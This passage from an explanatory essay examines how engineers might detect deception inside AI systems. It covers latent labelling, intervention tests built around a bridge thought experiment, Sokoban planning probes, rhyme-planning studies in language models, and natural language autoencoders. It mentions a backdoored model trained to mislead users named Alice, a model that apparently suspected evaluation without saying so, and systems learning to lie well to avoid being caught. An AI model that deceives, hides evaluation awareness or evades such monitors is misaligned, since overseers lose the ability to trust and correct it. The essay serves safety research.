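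The engineers could easily catch this particular mistake by showing the model a dull lecture that uses the phrase and a happy family dinner that doesn't. Byrnes proposes further checks of this kind, including studying when the neurons are active and what they connect to.

Some rivals would be harder to remove, such as a latent for "people who look happy on camera", which would be active at the family dinner and inactive in the lecture hall. A commenter on the post points out that someone who can't tell a genuine smile from a pained one can only end up caring about lips that curve upwards. To remove this latent, the engineers would need footage of people who look happy but are not, and labellers who could tell the difference.

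The same method applied to deception could backfire. Videos often make a lie clear by showing someone expose it, so labellers would mark many scenes of one character accusing another of lying as deception. The engineers might then find a latent for accusations and make the system averse to it. Such a system would have a reason to avoid getting caught, which it could do by lying well.

Byrnes thinks the method is less suited to concepts about the system itself. To find the latent for "I am being corrigible and helpful", where corrigible roughly means willing to accept correction, engineers would have to identify times when the system is sincerely helpful. They can't tell this from its actions, because it might be acting helpfully for some other purpose. "I am deceiving the user" poses the same problem, and with language models, role-play and changed beliefs make examples even harder to label.

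In the comments, Byrnes gives the example of two stories about a nice character that are identical until page 72, when the character in one of them turns out to have been a villain all along. A labeller who has finished both stories can mark the villain's earlier kindness as deceptive. But a model that has read only the first 71 pages has received the same input from either story, so no latent could reliably indicate which one it was reading. If the character were the AI system itself, the engineers would need the label before page 72.

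## Testing what a latent does in planning

The engineers now know what scenes the latent produces and which clips raise it, but not what the model uses it for. The latent might rise whenever someone lies without affecting the model's predictions of what the liar will do next or the system's own plans. To find out, the engineers can run a functional test, in which they change the latent inside the running model and check which predictions and plans change.

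### Someone else's deceit

Suppose the engineers want to know whether the model uses the latent to represent that Mara is deceiving Tom. They could go about it like this:

1. They choose a new situation for Mara and write down what each candidate concept implies she will do in it.
2. They show the model the original clip and let it infer its latents.
3. They set the suspected latent high, leave the others as the model inferred them, and record how likely the model thinks each of Mara's next moves is. Then they do the same with the latent low.
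4. They make equally large changes to other, randomly chosen latents, in case any big disturbance would have had the same effect.
5. They repeat the test with other people, places and kinds of lie.

The new situation could again involve Mara's daughter, this time running up the path towards the bridge. If the latent encodes deception, raising it should increase the probability the model gives to Mara grabbing the girl. If it encodes a furtive manner, raising it should make glancing about more probable without changing what happens to the girl. If it encodes false statements, raising it should make it more probable that the planks will break, but not that Mara knows they will.

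An actress would also stop her daughter, so the engineers need another situation to distinguish acting from lying. They could have Tom stop and say he'll go round by the road instead. A liar would try to talk him out of it, while an actress would tell him that isn't his line.

This test resembles a counterfactual variant, since the engineers again change one latent and look for differences. But here the model has already processed one fixed clip, so differences in the footage can't explain the result. The engineers also choose an event on which the candidates' predictions differ and measure the probability the model assigns to it.

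If none of the predictions change, the model may keep the same information in several places, or the latent may register Mara's deceit without anything further depending on it. An alarm could still use a latent of the second kind, but engineers who wanted to make the system averse to deception would have attached the aversion to a latent that affects nothing else in the model.

### Two interventions on Mara

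A system can represent Mara's lie without lying to anyone, so its own plans need a separate test. In this test, Mara is the system, a planner at the near end of the bridge who chooses between saying "It's sound. Go on over" and saying nothing. Engineers can set two of her latents, one that represents the state of the planks and one that represents what Tom will believe after each option.

Speaking has a value of −1 for her, because she has to shout over the noise of the river. If she says nothing, Tom turns back, which has a value of 0. The liar wants Tom to fetch the doctor and assigns a value of 10 to his setting out across the bridge. The mistaken speaker assigns 10 to his getting across safely and −10 to his falling through. The actress assigns 10 to delivering her line.

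The engineers first make Mara predict that Tom will believe the bridge is sound whether or not she speaks. Then they undo this and set her own belief about the planks to "rotten". The table lists the values of speaking and of staying silent.

| | Liar | Mistaken speaker | Actress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Speaks (9 against 0) | Speaks (9 against 0) | Speaks (9 against 0) |
| Tom believes the bridge is sound whatever she does | Stays silent (9 against 10) | Stays silent (9 against 10) | Speaks (9 against 0) |
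| Her own belief is "rotten" | Speaks (9 against 0) | Stays silent (−11 against 0) | Speaks (9 against 0) |

The liar and the mistaken speaker both talk in order to change Tom's mind, so they have no reason to talk once his mind is made up, but the actress still has a line to deliver. She might warn Tom first if he really thought the planks were sound, but the ditch is only a foot deep. Setting Mara's belief to "rotten" changes nothing for the liar and the actress, who believed it already. The mistaken speaker now expects Tom to fall, so she stops talking.

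The clip is the same under all three readings, but each reading predicts a different pair of results from the two interventions. The test relies on the idea, shared by Bratman and by Ward and colleagues, that an intention can be identified by how a plan would adjust.

The table is missing one combination, which a conscientious warden would supply. Her job is to tell everyone who stops at the bridge what condition it is in. She would tell Tom the bridge was sound even if he already believed it, but she would stop saying so once she thought it was rotten.

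The guide who tells every walker "It's sound" out of habit shares a column with the actress, because they both carry on under either intervention. To separate them, the engineers could set a third latent so that Mara thinks the rehearsal is over, which would stop the actress but not the guide. Some trained models resemble the guide. Smith and colleagues mention one that researchers trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice. It probably wasn't trying to make Alice believe anything. If it wasn't, it should go on giving her wrong answers even when she is certain to believe them anyway.

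If Mara stops talking when the engineers fix Tom's belief, this shows that her reason for speaking depended on his belief, but not which belief she wanted him to have. In a double bluff, she says "It's sound" to convince him that it isn't. She would also fall silent then if he were bound to believe that it was sound, because talking would be pointless. The engineers can tell a liar from a double bluffer by the value she puts on silence, which rises from 0 to 10 for the liar, since she gets what she wanted without speaking, and stays at 0 for the double bluffer.

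If she goes on talking instead, she may have had more than one reason to speak. Suppose the liar also enjoys chatting to strangers and values a chat at 2. When Tom's belief is guaranteed, speaking is then worth 11 to her and silence is worth 10, so she speaks, as the actress would. Ward and colleagues give a similar example of a woman who gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, but who would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. To find all of an agent's reasons, the engineers would have to guarantee different combinations of outcomes. With 20 predicted outcomes there are over a million combinations, and Ward and colleagues accept that checking them all is impractical.

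The engineers also need a control to check whether any disturbance would have made Mara stop. Ward and colleagues included one in their experiments with GPT-4, where they gave the model the goal of making the user say "banana". The model stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but when the user mentioned an apple, it continued with a clue about a yellow fruit that monkeys love. If it had also stopped at "apple", any mention of fruit might have been enough to stop it.

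### Rerouting a plan in Sokoban

Nobody has yet run these two interventions on a planner that deceives people at bridges. But researchers have changed the plans inside simpler systems. The most thorough experiment uses Sokoban, a computer puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull the boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

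Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned the game over 250 million moves. It had no built-in world model or search procedure. It played as if it planned ahead, but it might only have learned many good habits.

The agent has three layers, and each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the 8-by-8 board. Bush and colleagues guessed that these numbers recorded the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each was labelled up, down, left, right or never. Using 3,000 games, they trained simple probes to predict these labels from the numbers. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets. When they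 made the agent stand still for five steps before playing, the routes became more accurate, as one would expect if it was using the time to plan.

This still didn't show that the agent followed the routes. So Bush and colleagues built levels with a short way and a long way to do the same thing. In some, the agent could take either way to reach the boxes, and in others it could push a box either way to a target. They made 25 levels of each type and turned or mirrored them to get 200. Left alone, the agent took the short way. To change its plan, they edited the numbers for selected squares:

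g′ = g + w_k

Here g is the list of 32 numbers for a square, and w_k is the list of weights the probe uses to recognize answer k. The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route. Where the long route began, they added the weights for its direction. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used the weights of untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

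| Layer changed | Agent takes the long way | Control | Box goes the long way | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In five of the six comparisons, changes of the same size made with untrained probes also sent the agent or the box the long way about 30% of the time. The success rate varied widely between untrained probes, so a single control could have been badly misleading. Changes made with the trained probes' weights still did much better, and in the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the routes read from the agent's activity changed along with its behaviour. This is hard to explain unless the agent acts on these representations.

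A planned push is much easier to test for than a planned deception, because the researchers could guess in advance what the agent would need to represent, and anyone can see which way a box goes. They also replaced parts of the plan without testing what the plan was for. To test its purpose, they would have had to guarantee an outcome, for instance by starting a level with one box already on its target.

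### Rhymes planned ahead and rhymes looked up

Language models provide a case closer to speech. A model writing a rhyming couplet could choose the rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or choose it first and write the line to end on it.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found active variables for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had started the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also switch on an unrelated word, such as "green", and get a line that led up to it. When they tested this on 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found variables for planned words in only about half of the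 poems they investigated, which may mean that the model doesn't always plan or that their tools missed some of its plans.

The change to the middle of the line matters most. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that planning requires an internal representation that causes the model to produce a later word (forward planning) and also causes it to write a lead-up that suits that word (backward planning). Being able to read a future word from the model's activity is not enough. One could read the next few numbers from a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, though it has nothing to plan. Backward planning resembles what Terror Bomber does when he works out how to reach the school. A model that has a rhyme ready but doesn't write towards it is more like someone who expects Tom to fall and does nothing to arrange it.

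Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models ranging in size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" here, a model must already represent the upcoming word "accountant". The largest model usually wrote "an", while the smallest always wrote "a". When the researchers switched off the variables for the planned noun, models that had correctly written "an" did worse. When they multiplied those variables by five in cases where a model had failed, it did much better. Boosting random variables didn't help. Switching off or boosting the noun's variables had little effect on sentences that needed "a", presumably because "a" is more common and a model can get it right without planning.

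The results for couplets were weaker. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted a different one. The largest model then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60%. But the words in between were no better suited to the new rhyme than the original words had been. The model was choosing its rhyme in advance (forward planning) but hardly adjusting the earlier words to lead up to it (backward planning).

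Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, are more positive. They complain that the evidence from Claude consists of a few persuasive examples from one model that outsiders can't inspect, so they tested 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They computed the average difference in internal activity between, say, lines ending in "-ing" and lines ending in "-ight", and added it at a single position. This changed the rhyme in nearly all the models. To look for backward planning, they took second lines the models had written, removed the last word and the first line, and had each model fill in the gap. Every model supplied a word with the right rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words did favour the rhyme to some extent. This standard is easier to meet than Hanna and Ameisen's, which probably explains part of the disagreement.

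Where the change takes effect also matters. If researchers alter the last word of the first line, the rhyme may change only because the model uses that word directly when it generates the rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the last word and the line break separately. In the larger models of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the internal activity at the line break. They then copied the line-break activity from a couplet with a different rhyme into the model. In Gemma-3-27B, this redirected the rhyme in up to 63% of samples, with a wide confidence interval of 48% to 78% because the estimate rests on only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, although the probe had worked there too, and the models still relied on the last word of the first line.

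Two of these models hold accurate information about the coming rhyme in a place where they apparently don't use it. A researcher who had only the probe would have concluded that all three were planning. The engineers could make the same mistake with a latent that reliably predicts whether the system's next remark will mislead someone.

### Can the engineers do without such tests?

These experiments show that functional tests are possible, at least for simple plans. The argument that engineers can't avoid them goes roughly like this:

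1. The engineers want to rely on the label "deception" in situations they haven't checked.
2. In some of those situations, a liar behaves just like a mistaken speaker or an actress.
3. What separates these people is what they would do if their beliefs or prospects changed.
4. To learn whether a latent captures this, the engineers have to change beliefs or prospects inside the model and see what follows.

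The bridge scene is enough to support the claim that such people can behave alike. The other premises are more open to challenge.

Some engineers don't need a latent's label to hold in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a system monitors a single footbridge, where everyone who inspects the planks signs a book in front of the camera. A latent for "signed the book on a day when the planks were unsound and then told someone the bridge was sound" would work about as well as one for deception, even though it encodes the wrong concept. The engineers could establish this with paired contrasts alone, so narrow tools don't always need functional tests. But the latent works only while people keep signing the book, and a liar who found out about the system would stop signing it.

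Engineers can also change beliefs and prospects by changing the model's input. If the question is about a character in a film, they can write a warden into the story. Changing the model's internals may be quicker or more precise, but well-chosen contrasts between inputs could in principle be enough.

Changing the outside situation is a less reliable way to study the system's own plans. The engineers would have to stage a situation in which it had something to gain by misleading them, and it might realize this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was under evaluation without saying so. A system that suspects a test may behave well for that reason. Engineers could study a plan without staging anything if they held fixed the system's prediction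 of what the user will believe. It is hard to see what could replace this kind of evidence when a capable system is free to choose what it says.

But no finite set of tests can exclude every rival explanation. Two yes-or-no interventions can separate at most four kinds of speaker, and ten can separate at most 1,024. The bridge example already has six, counting the warden, the guide and the double bluffer. In the Sokoban experiment, Bush and colleagues' probes learned "never" from squares the agent didn't go on to enter, including walls, so the weights might partly represent "blocked". An agent that mistakenly thought the short route was blocked would also take the long way round, so the experiment doesn't rule out that explanation.

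Functional tests improve on scenes because an intervention can target the point on which two interpretations differ, whereas no number of reruns of the bridge clip will separate a liar from an actress who looks just like her. To test the rival interpretation in Sokoban, one could add the weights for "never" to a square that a box has to cross and see whether the agent treats the box as stuck or looks for another way to move it. Any rival that survives many such tests has to match deception's predictions about what the system will do across a wide range of changes, and the closer the match, the less harm using the wrong name can do.

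### Descriptions in words

Translating the model's internal activity into English would be simpler, and this is becoming possible. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term goal of fully explaining how neural networks work to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write catches less. Turning internal activity into text has proved easier than explaining it completely. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

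The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed, works with two copies of a language model. A verbalizer V receives a list of numbers h from inside the model under study and writes a description. A reconstructor R sees only the description and tries to recover the numbers. The researchers train both to minimize the average of

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original numbers and the recovered ones. The trained versions account for 60 to 80% of the variation in the numbers.

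An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

The formula does not reward a description for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the text readable by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude, but the descriptions still contain invented details. For a passage about a royal dynasty, a description may name a king the passage never mentions. They found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across several neighbouring words.

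Suppose the latent in the example of the engineers at the bridge is described as "the speaker is lying to the listener". If the verbalizer uses "lying" for every false assurance, and the reconstructor interprets the word the same way, they can still recover the numbers accurately. The formula does not favor reserving "lying" for cases in which the speaker knows the assurance is false.

A description is therefore a hypothesis, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues test theirs partly by intervention. They returned to the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activity. When they added enough of it, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings,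 as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The change worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. The researchers suggest that they may have intervened at the wrong layer, that the plan may be spread over several words, or that the reconstruction may have been imperfect.

There is no independent record of what the model believes, so they couldn't check as directly whether it really suspected an evaluation. Instead, they checked that descriptions of such suspicions were more common in test transcripts than in real use, and less common after they made the tests more realistic. This paired contrast can leave other explanations open, such as that the descriptions reflect text that looks artificial.

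Verbal descriptions may eventually make functional tests much easier to run. If the method improves, the engineers could find the passage describing Mara's belief that the planks are sound, change "sound" to "rotten", and see whether she still speaks. They would still have to carry out the intervention, even though they could write it in English.

### No part called "deception"

The levels-of-description objection could undermine the whole search. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* distinguishes intentional descriptions of a system, which attribute beliefs and desires to it ("the model is trying to fool the user"), from algorithmic descriptions, which explain how it computes its outputs. Interpretability researchers mostly produce algorithmic descriptions, but calling a system deceptive is an intentional description. Even a very good understanding of the mechanism might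 therefore not reveal whether the system is deceiving anyone.

In the convenient case, a single internal variable corresponds to the mental state. Refusal in some language models comes close to this, since pushing their activity in one direction reliably makes them refuse a request. But deception might consist of several simpler states, or the model might represent the same fact in several overlapping ways. The state might also be tacit, meaning that it exists only in how the whole process runs. For example, a chess program that searches through possible moves can know that one move is better than another, although no single variable records this.

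The essay borrows a comparison from Gilbert Ryle, in which a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and playing fields, then asks where the university is. The visitor is mistaken to look for one more building, because the university is the way these things are organized. Engineers who look for the deception latent may be making the same mistake.

This is a serious objection to labelling a latent "deception". It is a weaker objection to the two interventions on Mara, because neither needs a latent for deception. One needs a latent for her prediction of what Tom will believe, and the other needs a latent for her belief about the planks. The engineers then recognize deception from the pattern of what she does. The essay similarly proposes breaking strategic deception down into simpler capabilities, such as modelling the world, oneself and the user, and studying those separately.

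The difficulty returns if the simpler states are also scattered or tacit. Ma and Rui found a mild version of it in Gemma-3-27B. They tested which attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, move the rhyme to the line break. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect, and replacing the top three together had almost none. Replacing the top five changed the rhyme 46% of the time, about three quarters of the effect of replacing all the activity at that point. Testing the heads only one by one would therefore have wrongly suggested that none of them mattered.

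Mara's belief that the planks are rotten could be spread out in the same way. If the engineers changed only part of it, she might carry on talking, and they would mistake an honest woman for a liar. They can guard against this by checking that the intervention also changes other things that depend on the belief, such as whether she would walk onto the bridge herself. If the belief were wholly tacit, they would have nothing to set, so they would have to show her the rot and accept that this might change other things about her.

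### Millions of entries

Byrnes doubts that anyone could do all this in time. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he grants that with enough time, people might understand any given entry in a brain-like AGI's world model. But some entries may be hard to describe, like the thousands of unspoken rules of thumb that a charismatic salesperson uses, and there would be millions of entries to study. The system would also keep learning, so its world model and desires would change while people were studying them.

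A rough calculation supports him. If a world model has five million entries and each functional test takes ten minutes, testing them one after another would take 95 years. With a thousand copies of the model running in parallel, it would take 35 days. By then the original would have had five more weeks of experience, so some results would be out of date.

The engineers could use verbal descriptions and paired contrasts to pick out a few hundred entries that might relate to deception, and run the functional tests only on those. AI systems could do much of the work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents found the cause of its misbehaviour more often than agents without the tool.

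Starting from the plan may be better still. When the system is about to do something important, such as telling a user that a bridge is safe, the engineers could run the two interventions on that plan alone. They would need to know where the system stores its belief about the bridge and its prediction of the user's belief, but not what the other five million entries mean. Because the system keeps learning, they would also have to use plans whose purpose they already knew to check regularly that they were still changing the right variables.

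Such checks take time and may require pausing the system. Byrnes expects that if a developer keeps stopping to look inside its AGI, it will lose out to a more careless competitor that runs its own at full speed.
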